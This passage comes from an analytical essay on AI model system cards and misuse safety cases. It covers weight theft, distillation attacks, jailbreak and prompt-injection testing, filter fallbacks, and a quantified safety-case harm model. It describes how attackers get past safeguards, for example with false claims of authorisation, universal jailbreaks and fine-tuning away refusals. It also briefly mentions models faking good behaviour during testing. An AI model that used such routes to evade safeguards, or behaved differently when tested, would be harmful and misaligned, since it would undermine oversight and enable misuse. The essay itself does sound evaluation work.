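Corporate espionage is harder to classify, because a large technology company could afford a level 4 operation. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams at those companies but probably could not. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their personal impression, the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including a host's staff with physical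 access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The ASL-3 report requires hosts to have equivalent security controls. But the public documents don't make clear whether a host's executives count as sophisticated insiders. If they do, the standard doesn't cover some of the people with the strongest commercial motive.

### The current policy

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

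Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the product "or via theft of model weights". Making that argument would probably require precautions against opportunistic theft.

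The recommendations become stricter for more capable models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends about the same level but wants the developer's argument to cover teams backed by leading states, except states bound by a credible agreement on AI safety. SL4 is not designed to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, which are at level 5, so the recommended security falls short of what the argument must cover if any leading state is outside such an agreement.

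The automated-research recommendation also calls for protection against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic therefore treats insiders as a serious risk at that threshold, although in 2025 it considered them a minor one for ASL-3.

### Adding the two risks

To see how much theft matters, let f be the chance in a given year that someone gets sustained dangerous help through the product, t the chance that someone steals the weights, and q the chance that the thief then removes the safeguards and gets the same help. If the two routes are independent, the total risk is

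1 − (1 − f) × (1 − t × q).

Suppose the filters are very good, so that f is 0.1 per cent, while t is 2 per cent and q is 95 per cent. The values of f and t are invented, but that of q is consistent with how easily researchers have removed refusals from open-weight models. The total is then about 2 per cent, nearly all of it from theft. Making the filters twice as good would lower the total only to 1.95 per cent, whereas halving the chance of theft would lower it to about 1.05 per cent. With f and q at these values, theft is the larger risk whenever t is above roughly 0.105 per cent, or one chance in 950 per year.

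Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the risk from theft also grows over time. If the chance of theft is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 9.6 per cent. Better public models may offset some of this risk by making an old stolen copy less useful.

The calculation treats one successful attacker the same as a thousand, but Anthropic's argument for excluding insiders depends on the number of attackers. Suppose a universal jailbreak reaches 1,000 dangerous users before Anthropic fixes it. With the same figures, the expected number of dangerous users who gain access through the product is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1 per year. Theft adds only 0.019 if the thief is a single group that keeps the weights to itself, and in that case Anthropic's ranking is correct by a wide margin.

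But if one thief in ten publishes the weights and those weights reach the same 1,000 people, theft adds about 1.9 and becomes the larger risk. The two risks are equal when about 5 per cent of thieves publish. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how likely a stolen model is to spread, and the changelog gives no estimate of that.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This requires only prompt access, and the developer's filters do not apply to the resulting copy.

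In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed. As with the coded fine-tuning data that Davies and colleagues studied, each exchange can look harmless, so the host has to compare many accounts to find the pattern.

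These numbers measure how much the accounts collected, not how much the rivals' models improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong hacking results don't establish how much distillation helped, because Moonshot traced the skill to its own training. Distillation also copies less of a model than stealing its weights does. A rival that asks directly about biological weapons will run into the classifiers, but it can still collect answers on programming or general science, which may make its model more useful for harm.

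Neither part of the ASL-3 report covers distillation well. The product part is about jailbreaks used to get help with weapons, and the six routes to theft that Anthropic lists all involve breaking into systems or misusing access to them. An earlier version of the policy included a commitment to guard against distillation at ASL-2, the level below. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because models at that level had not reached dangerous thresholds, but noted that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models".

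Anthropic's newer defences, such as Fable 5's classifiers for copying attempts and the check on recorded reasoning, are system-level safeguards aimed at customers. To judge how well they work, outsiders would need to know how many exchanges a group of linked accounts can collect before Anthropic stops them.

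## What the system cards of late 2026 say about attackers

Developers publish a new system card with almost every model, and for most readers the card is the only document that ties a particular model to a claim about misuse. To interpret the claim, readers need to know which inputs the attacker controlled, whether the attacker could adapt, and how much time or money the attacker had. They also need to know who tested the model, which version they tested, and whether they considered fine-tuning, activation access and theft.

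Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, came out on September 1. The 5.2 versions followed in November with the same arrangement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, is from August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is from February, before the Gemini 4 models. According to Google DeepMind's website, Google publishes its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards.

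The table below covers one passage on misuse for each company's models. The GPT-6.2 Astra passage comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside tester. The Grok 4.1 passage comes from a card that xAI (2025) published a year ago, and the Gemini 3 Pro passage comes from a safety report published the same month. The marks apply only to these passages, so a detail marked "absent" may appear elsewhere in the same document.

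| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | "All variants with production safeguards refused the task" | Rates at which the model answered harmful requests | Scenarios in which the model gives "threat actors meaningful uplift" |
| Inputs the attacker controls | Absent | Implied: the requests in a benchmark | Stated: "User Jailbreak" and "System Jailbreak" | Absent |
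| Can the attacker adapt? | Absent | Absent | Implied: no, since these are "single-turn requests" | Absent |
| Time or money | Absent | Implied: the whole assessment took under three weeks | Absent | Absent |
| Version tested | Stated: Fable 5.1, which has the public safeguards | Stated: "production safeguards" | Stated: "the underlying model" | Implied: Gemini 3 Pro, with no mention of its filters |
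| Fine-tuning, activations or theft | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Who did the work | Implied: Anthropic ("We") | Stated: SecureBio | Stated: xAI, with "an internal dataset" | Stated in part: "internal expert judgement" and outside sources |

The developers are clearest about which version they tested and vaguest about the attacker's effort.

### Which version of the model was tested

Anthropic promises in the Fable 5.1 card that "each section states which configuration of the model it evaluated". Readers need this information to interpret a safety claim, because the results come from at least three versions. Fable 5.1 has the safeguards that public users encounter. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights with looser safeguards. A third, "helpful-only" version comes from a different stage or branch of training and has no safeguards.

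Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in two incompatible ways. In the summary, it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable. In the methods section, it "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". The second description can't be literally true, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It probably means that Anthropic had switched off the filters for high-risk subjects but left the trained refusals in place.

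A thief could train away Mythos's refusals, so the results for the helpful-only version are a better guide to what a thief could do than the results for the version that refuses. They are still an imperfect guide, because nobody has trained the helpful-only version to be more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version could run online influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

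Two names for one set of weights are easy to mix up. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the models' *System Card* (2026). The corrections were to capability results, so no claim about misuse depended on them.

### When results carry over between versions

Developers sometimes test one version of a model and draw conclusions about another. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, a category that included cooperating with a user's misuse. It said Fable 5 would show a similar level because the underlying model was the same.

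For misuse, this inference is usually conservative. If an attacker can't get help from a model with few safeguards, adding safeguards should not make the attack easier. But Fable's filters can also pass a request to a weaker Claude model, which has its own weaknesses.

The substitution seems to have mattered in the Fable 5.1 tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that every successful break in the card's attack tests happened on the fallback model. If so, Anthropic could accurately say that nobody broke the Fable 5.1 model in those tests, even though attackers broke the product called Fable 5.1. How much this matters depends on the harm. A criminal who wants the strongest available hacking help gets less from a weaker model, but one who wants to trick a company's AI assistant into sending out private files may not care which model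 sends them.

The safeguards also affect ordinary test scores. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. xAI handles this well in the Grok 4.6 card by labeling its rival's scores "Fable 5 (max, with fallback)", which shows readers that the scores belong to a system of several models.

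xAI writes that its own results come from "the final deployed checkpoint of Grok 4.6" unless it states otherwise, and that it never falls back to other models. The first statement rules out an early version that differs from the one on sale. But a checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so the phrase does not settle whether xAI's filters were running during a test. A "deployed checkpoint" tested without filters is still a bare model.

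Outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra carefully distinguished which safeguards were on. SecureBio describes three kinds of variant: one without OpenAI's biological filters, an unreleased "railfree" one that also lacked the model's own biological safeguards, and ones with all safeguards on. AISI tested the model's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

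Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even without those problems, the result would describe what the model can do for someone the safeguards don't stop, such as a thief, a trusted customer with looser safeguards or an attacker with a very good jailbreak. It is poor evidence of what a member of the public could do with an ordinary account, and Thesis9 rightly warns against reading it that way.

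### Robust against whom?

Several of these cards use the word "robust", which covers more than one kind of attacker. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has one part on jailbreaks and another on prompt injection. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection. A model may resist one of these attacks far better than the other.

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date on the external Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark". The claim covers one benchmark and compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones. Shortening it to "our most robust model to date" would remove the limit to one benchmark. Even the full claim gives a ranking without a success rate, so the model could rank first and still be weak.

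Anthropic was less careful in announcing the next version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse" and gives this as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone. The decision to release it to everyone depends on whether "strong" means that the safeguards stop a teenager who soon gives up or that they stop a team of specialists for a month.

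Some reassuring figures involve no attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. The simulation is a sensible way to check whether a model misbehaves on its own during normal work, but the result shouldn't count as evidence against misuse, because OpenAI's employees were presumably not trying to attack anyone.

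### Refusing a request and resisting an attack

xAI's results for Grok 4.1 are easy to misread, although xAI sets them out unusually clearly. It reused an internal set of requests that violate its policy, sent each as a single message, and had another AI model judge whether Grok helped. It then added jailbreaks, and it reported those in the user's message separately from those in the system prompt.

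| Test | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 7% | 5% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 2% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 2% | 0% |
| AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents | 14% | 4% |

The jailbreaks made the attack on Grok 4.1 less successful, likely because xAI used familiar ones whose wording made the harmful purpose easier for the model to recognise. Readers could mistakenly conclude that the model resists jailbreakers better than it resists ordinary people.

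That can't be right, because a jailbreaker can also send the plain request. With reasoning on, someone who tries all three approaches gets an answer to at least 7 per cent of the requests, and to 11 per cent if each approach works on different requests. The 2 per cent figure measures a poor set of jailbreaks, and the figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher than 11 per cent. Athalye and colleagues described the same warning sign for image classifiers, that an attacker with more options appears to do worse.

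Refusal rates for questions don't transfer to agent tasks. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 helped with 14 per cent of the harmful agent tasks, twice its rate for plain questions. Later results for Kimi K3.1 Pro also showed a difference between questions and tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers refusals and attacks separately. Tests with "challenging prompts" are in the chapter on model safety, while jailbreaks have their own section, divided into static and multi-turn tests. "Static" means that the attacks are fixed in advance, so the attacker doesn't learn from the model's replies. "Multi-turn" is less clear, because a conversation can follow a script or change course after each answer.

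OpenAI has also said that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in cyber. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks among its own fixed attacks, and OpenAI's filters were running. Readers can't compare OpenAI's percentages with FAR.AI's zero unless they know which attacks OpenAI chose and whether its filters were on.

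A weakness to attackers can also appear outside a card's chapters on cyber and harmful requests, where a reader who checks only those chapters would miss it. Anthropic says in its summary of the alignment tests that Mythos 5.1 accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5". An attacker needs only prompt access to exploit this by pretending to be a security tester, and a false claim of authority was one of the three attacks that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

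### One success rate for the filters and the model

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra contains the best recent example of why a single figure is not enough. One test measures whether a model will help someone evade screening, presumably the screening meant to keep dangerous biological materials from people who would misuse them. Every version with OpenAI's full safeguards refused throughout, so SecureBio would have reported a perfect score if it had tested only those versions.

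It also tested an early version with the biological filters off, and that version rarely refused. Earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had done better with the filters off. Nearly all the protection on this task came from the filters, and nobody could have known that from the combined result.

A short calculation shows how thoroughly filters can hide a weak model. Let u be the chance that a harmful request and its answer get past the filters, and m the chance that the model helps when they do. The chance of harmful help is

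u × m.

As an invented example, suppose the filters miss one request in a thousand. If the model helps with 95 per cent of the requests that reach it, 0.095 per cent of all requests succeed. If it helps with only 5 per cent, 0.005 per cent succeed. A tester who sends 1,000 requests has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing none succeed with the first model and about a 95 per cent chance with the second, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two models. If the filters fail or someone steals the weights, the first model will help with 95 per cent of requests and the second with 5 per cent.

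SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI responded with updated versions on November 6. With the filters still off, the new version refused every request on the task. The public release followed on November 17.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed. SecureBio says its variants share a checkpoint but have different safeguard configurations. If that includes the updated version, the new refusals may come from instructions or settings that OpenAI adds when it runs the model, which someone who stole the weights could leave out. If OpenAI retrained the model, the refusals are in the weights, although a thief could still try to remove them. A refusal on this benchmark also shows only how the model treats those particular requests, and someone who rewords them might get an answer.

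### One interface standing for all of them

When xAI published its system card, Grok 4.6 was available through the company's API, its coding agent, the Cursor code editor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and outside gateways such as OpenRouter and Databricks. xAI planned to add its website, its mobile apps and the X platform. The weights may be identical across these channels, but an attacker on the API can write the system prompt, while someone using the Word add-in probably can't. The add-in may also have its own instructions, and a gateway may have its own rules on accounts.

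xAI's list of channels is helpful because it tells outsiders which interfaces to ask about. "Results are on the final deployed checkpoint" covers the part that all the channels share, and a single refusal rate for that checkpoint would not show which channel is the easiest to abuse. Attackers can choose, so the weakest channel matters more than the average.

Anthropic gives evidence that the interface affects how safely a model responds. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In tests on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of both single requests and longer conversations. Developers who use the API can write their own system prompt and leave those instructions out. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both sets of results when it could have published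 only the better ones from claude.ai.

It also divides its prompt-injection tests into coding, computer use and web browsing, which give attackers different opportunities. Anyone can publish a web page that the model might read, but planting text in a company's private code usually requires some other access first.

### "We have not found evidence"

Anthropic writes of Fable 5.1, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This is clearly worded as the result of a search, but its meaning depends on how hard people searched, and the card's summary gives no hours, budget or number of testers. For Fable 5 in June, Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty, with no universal jailbreak found.

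The number of hours testers spend without finding a jailbreak helps readers estimate how common jailbreaks could be. The rule of three, which FAR.AI applied to numbers of attacks, also works for hours: the average search probably takes at least a third of the time spent without success. Two teams could both write "we have not found a jailbreak", but a team that had searched for 1,000 hours could be fairly confident that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average, while a team that had searched for 40 hours could say only that it takes at least 13. The calculation assumes that attackers are no better than the testers and that the rate of discovery stays the same, which is doubtful. A hundred people who each try for ten hours may all repeat the obvious ideas, while five people with 200 hours each have time to build on what they learn.

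The June and September statements also cover different kinds of jailbreak, so they can't be compared directly. The sentence about Fable 5.1 doesn't rule out jailbreaks below "critical", the top level of the severity scale that Anthropic began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the June dispute. A universal jailbreak that adds little to existing tools might fall below that level.

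Anthropic also changed what the safeguards are supposed to stop. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass, so part of any fall in jailbreaks between the two versions would come from this change.

Anthropic does give times for its capability tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the newer card's results from a 16-hour exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 people on a task about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have completed it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A sentence on jailbreaks could just as briefly include the same three details: who took part, how long they had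 and what they were compared with.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that Anthropic does not make clear how much higher these results would have had to be to cross its next threshold for biological risk. Jailbreak tests have the same problem, because a developer that sets no pass mark in advance can describe almost any number of hours as enough.

### Attackers with more than prompts

The Fable 5.1 card is over 200 pages long, but neither its contents list nor Grok 4.6's has a heading for attacks that use fine-tuning, altered activations or stolen weights. Anthropic does examine Fable 5.1's activations, but to check whether the model's apparent good behaviour is reliable, not whether an attacker could use them to suppress a refusal.

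This is partly because the companies cover the theft of model weights in other documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the security of model weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy for all of Google's frontier models, also covers theft. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the April update, Google now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's second security level.

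Google's standard specifies types of thief, which most model cards don't do. It does not define which employees count as insiders, an ambiguity that also troubled critics of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

Covering theft in a separate policy avoids repetition, but someone who reads only the card may not realise that its refusal rates depend on that policy preventing theft. Developers who publish their weights can't treat theft separately. For them, "the final deployed checkpoint" describes only the file as released, and an attacker can modify Kimi K3.1 Pro or gpt-oss after downloading it.

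### Why developers leave things out

Some omissions protect the public. Anthropic withheld its weapons scenarios in 2025 for this reason. A card that included a working jailbreak or the exact weak point of a filter would help attackers. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August risk report, with a section on what it redacted.

Google DeepMind gives another reason for caution. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google uses them to compare how serious different scenarios are. This is the clearest passage in the report because it shows readers how far to trust the estimates. Google also frames the risk as "uplift", the help an attacker gets beyond what was already available, so its claim is about added risk.

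Neither reason explains why a card would omit the attacker's access, the hours of testing or the state of the filters. An attacker learns very little from knowing that testers could write the system prompt and spent 300 hours testing. The hours might show that the developer hardly tested at all, but that would be more useful to customers and regulators than to an attacker. FAR.AI published the number of attacks it tried and what they cost without publishing the attacks, and SecureBio named each version it tested and the dates on which it had access.

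Rapid releases may explain the cards' imprecision more than secrecy does. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, and OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 cards within eleven weeks of each other. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected four evaluation results, including one on hacking and one on self-harm. Developers with so little time between models are likely to reuse tests and wording, and wording that was precise for one model can be vague or wrong for the next.

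## A safety case that states its assumptions

Readers of a system card often have to work out for themselves which attacker a figure covers. In a safety case, the developer has to describe the attacker, because that description is one of the premises. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary company whose customers use an AI assistant through an API. The group that wrote it included researchers from AISI and from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

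The company tested the assistant without safeguards and found that it could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so the company can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous. It has to show that the safeguards slow misuse enough to keep the risk acceptable.

### The claim and the attacker

The company claims that the assistant adds at most a threshold T of expected harm. The company chooses the unit, such as deaths or dollars per year, and converts the verbal risk levels in its safety policy into numbers. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 deaths a year.

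The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The argument doesn't cover a trained biologist with a laboratory, so the company also needs experts to confirm that the assistant could push risk above T only through novices following one particular route to harm.

The company uses trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and its filters on any jailbreaks it finds.

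### Measuring the attacker's effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a weapons project or similar plan. They keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune them to the test. Red-teamers, whom the company pays to attack its system, then try to get the assistant to answer the requests. They can word a request however they like, split it into parts and start with the easiest ones. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the assistant without safeguards.

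Each red-teamer's result is a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards. The curve is more informative than a success rate. It stays flat and then climbs steeply if the red-teamer searches for three weeks before finding a universal jailbreak, but rises slowly and steadily if they need a new trick for every request.

Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the company measures their effect separately. The red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the company adds a time penalty for each ban. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

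Daily retraining needs a similar correction. A red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the company fixes it. So in the test, the company also retrains after every three fulfilled requests, which its experts think is the most a novice could use in a day.

### From effort to expected harm

Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and P(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

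R = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt.

The company calculates R₀ for a world without the assistant and R₂ for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The harm the assistant adds is

U = R₂ − R₀.

Experts estimate a, D, f and the success curve without the assistant, P₀. They also use the results of capability tests to estimate P₁, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. (The paper prints P₁ in its formula for R₀, which must be a slip, since the text defines R₀ as the risk with no assistant.)

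The red team's results turn P₁ into P₂, the curve with safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get r of them past the safeguards, then

P₂(r/Q + E(r)) = P₁(r/Q).

Suppose Q is 3, so a novice with an unguarded assistant makes 90 requests in 30 days. If getting 90 requests past the safeguards takes another 120 days, the novice needs 150 days to make the same progress. Anyone who gives up sooner has a lower chance of success, which is how the safeguards reduce harm in this model.

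Clymer and colleagues publish no values for these inputs, but GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives figures that could be used for some of them. It considers AI systems that enable many more science graduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. In that scenario, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

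If those figures describe an assistant without safeguards, the safeguards above would cut the attackers' useful time to a fifth. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of success is proportional to useful time, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.2 per cent. That is 0.05 percentage points above the level without AI and adds about 700 expected deaths a year. This is below an invented threshold of 1,000, so the company could release the assistant.

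The formula underestimates the risk when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took nine days for each useful day instead of four, the formula would give an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, lower than if the assistant did not exist. Real attackers would notice the wasted time and carry on without the assistant, so the company should treat any negative U as zero.

The baseline R₀ also depends on rival models, as it did in OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss. Timm and colleagues warn that people whom one model refuses could "shop around for another one".

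### After release

Safeguards may weaken after release, when many more people are looking for ways around them. The company therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, it keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, and it corrects any dangerous change within a month. If it can't repair the safeguards in that time, it restricts access.

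To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate novices who begin attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at a chosen moment. The risk does not jump immediately, because the novices still need weeks or months to finish. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to pass T, so a company that reacts within one month is in time.

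The month starts when the company identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulates for d months before anyone at the company learns of it, the correction arrives in time only if

d + 1 < 3.

The company therefore has less than two months to find the jailbreak. The simulation's settings are only on a companion website, so readers can't check the three-month figure from the paper alone. The paper's pseudo-code also double-counts progress made before the jailbreak. This would exaggerate the risk, though the software that produced the published graph may not have the same error.

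### The argument and its assumptions

The final argument has three main claims: that the assistant can raise risk above T only by helping novices along the chosen route, that this risk stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its policies, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

Much of the evidence listed under these claims is "expert assessment" of whether the requests are representative, the harm model is cautious and its inputs are right. The argument also requires the assistant to behave the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by saying that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

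The harm model and the simulation rest on nine assumptions. According to the paper, some of the first six are false, but a developer can make all six conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. The paper does not supply most of the evidence suggested here.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | Trials in which novices attempt a harmless version of the work | A faster route to the same harm |
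| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Police records and data on banned accounts | A war or a famous attack that inspires imitators |
| Attempts are independent | Investigations that find no contact between attackers | A forum where one success teaches the rest |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Trials comparing novices with and without it | An assistant that makes attacks more destructive or encourages more people to try |
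| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Logs of real misuse | Attackers who ask only about the step where they are stuck |
| Extra answers beyond a fixed number per day don't help | Trials with different daily limits | Attackers who save months of answers before a fix |
| Failed safeguards return the assistant to its behaviour before mitigation | Tests in which jailbroken answers are no better than unguarded ones | Further training that makes the model more dangerous than the unguarded version |
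| After a jailbreak, a novice's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they now have | Trials that give novices the unguarded assistant halfway through | Novices who have finished everything except the steps the assistant refused to explain |
| A published jailbreak does not change how often or when people try | Account data from before and after earlier jailbreaks | News coverage that attracts new attackers |

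The assumption about failed safeguards is cautious for attackers who can only send prompts, because a jailbreak may make answers worse but is unlikely to make the model more capable than it was without safeguards. The assumption about published jailbreaks, however, understates the risk. If publicity doubled the number of attempts in the GovAI example, the added harm would rise from 12,000 to about 26,000 expected deaths a year. The risk would also pass T sooner, leaving the company less time to react.

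The daily limit on useful answers matters because someone with a universal jailbreak could otherwise collect hundreds of answers in one day and keep them after the company has fixed the problem. The limit is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but the company's one-month response would be much less useful against a novice who can predict most of the questions.

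### Changing the attacker's access

The imaginary company's attacker can send any input but can't train the model or copy it. Using the GovAI figures and the same threshold of 1,000 expected deaths a year, three changes in access have these effects if they last:

| Access | Term that changes | Expected deaths added per year | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, as assessed | None | About 700 | Yes |
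| Prompts, with a public universal jailbreak | E(r) falls almost to zero | 12,000 | Only if the company finds and fixes it in time |
| A fine-tuning service | E(r) falls, and P₁ may rise | About 4,900, if evasion takes one day per useful day | Not without a new evaluation |
| Leaked weights | E(r) falls almost to zero for good, and P₁ may rise | 12,000 or more | No |

Clymer and colleagues planned for a public jailbreak. Their conclusion still holds if one appears, because the harm takes three months to build up and the company can change the system or shut it off before then.

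If the company opens a fine-tuning service, the old curves describe a weaker attacker than the one it now faces. Customers could train away the refusals, and they may also teach the model specialist skills it lacked, which would raise P₁. The company could no longer claim that its red-teamers have at least as much access as real attackers. It could let the red-teamers train models too and measure their curves again. The conclusion might then hold, but only if the filters, identity checks and bans are strong enough without the refusals.

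The argument fails if the weights leak, because the company can't correct or withdraw the stolen copy within a month, or ever. The three-month delay would then serve only as a warning.

Society could still reduce the harm in other ways, such as better vaccines or stronger defences for infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but note that they would lower the damage per success or the chance of success. To bring 12,000 expected deaths a year back down to 1,000, such measures would have to cut the damage from each epidemic to a twelfth.

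### Lack of ability, safeguards and theft

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It distinguishes two safety cases for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. In a "red teamed" case, the model has those skills, and the developer uses the results of test attacks on the safeguards to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

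An inability case, like Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, can hold against jailbreaks and still fail against retraining. Anthropic made an inability case for Claude Mythos 5.1 when it concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, that conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-team exercises. A developer using such failures as evidence has to show that the model couldn't do better, even after further training if attackers can train it.

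Clymer and colleagues' example is a safety case that uses red-teaming. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous skill, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". The harm model is an attempt to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

Google DeepMind treats securing the weights as a separate protection from trained refusals, monitoring and limits on who may use a model. But neither of its two misuse safety cases covers theft of the weights, so a developer that relies on safeguards needs a third argument, that the weights are secure against theft.

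AISI left theft out as well. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably including the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, which may block harmful use, keep attackers off the service or keep the other protections working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, with outsiders either producing it or checking it.
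4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

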